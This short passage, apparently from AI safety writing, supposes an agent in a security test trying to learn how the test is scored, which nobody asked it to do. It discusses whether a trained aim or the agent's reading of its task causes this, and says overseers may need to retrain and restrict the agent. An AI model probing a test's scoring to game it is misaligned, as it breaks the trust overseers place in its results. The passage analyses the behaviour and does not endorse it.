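Suppose an agent taking a security test tries to find out how the test is scored, which nobody asked it to do. This could come from an aim learned in training or from the way the agent interprets its task, and reading the written task isn't enough to tell which. Whoever corrects the agent may therefore have to change its training, and restrict what it can do until they have checked that the change worked.
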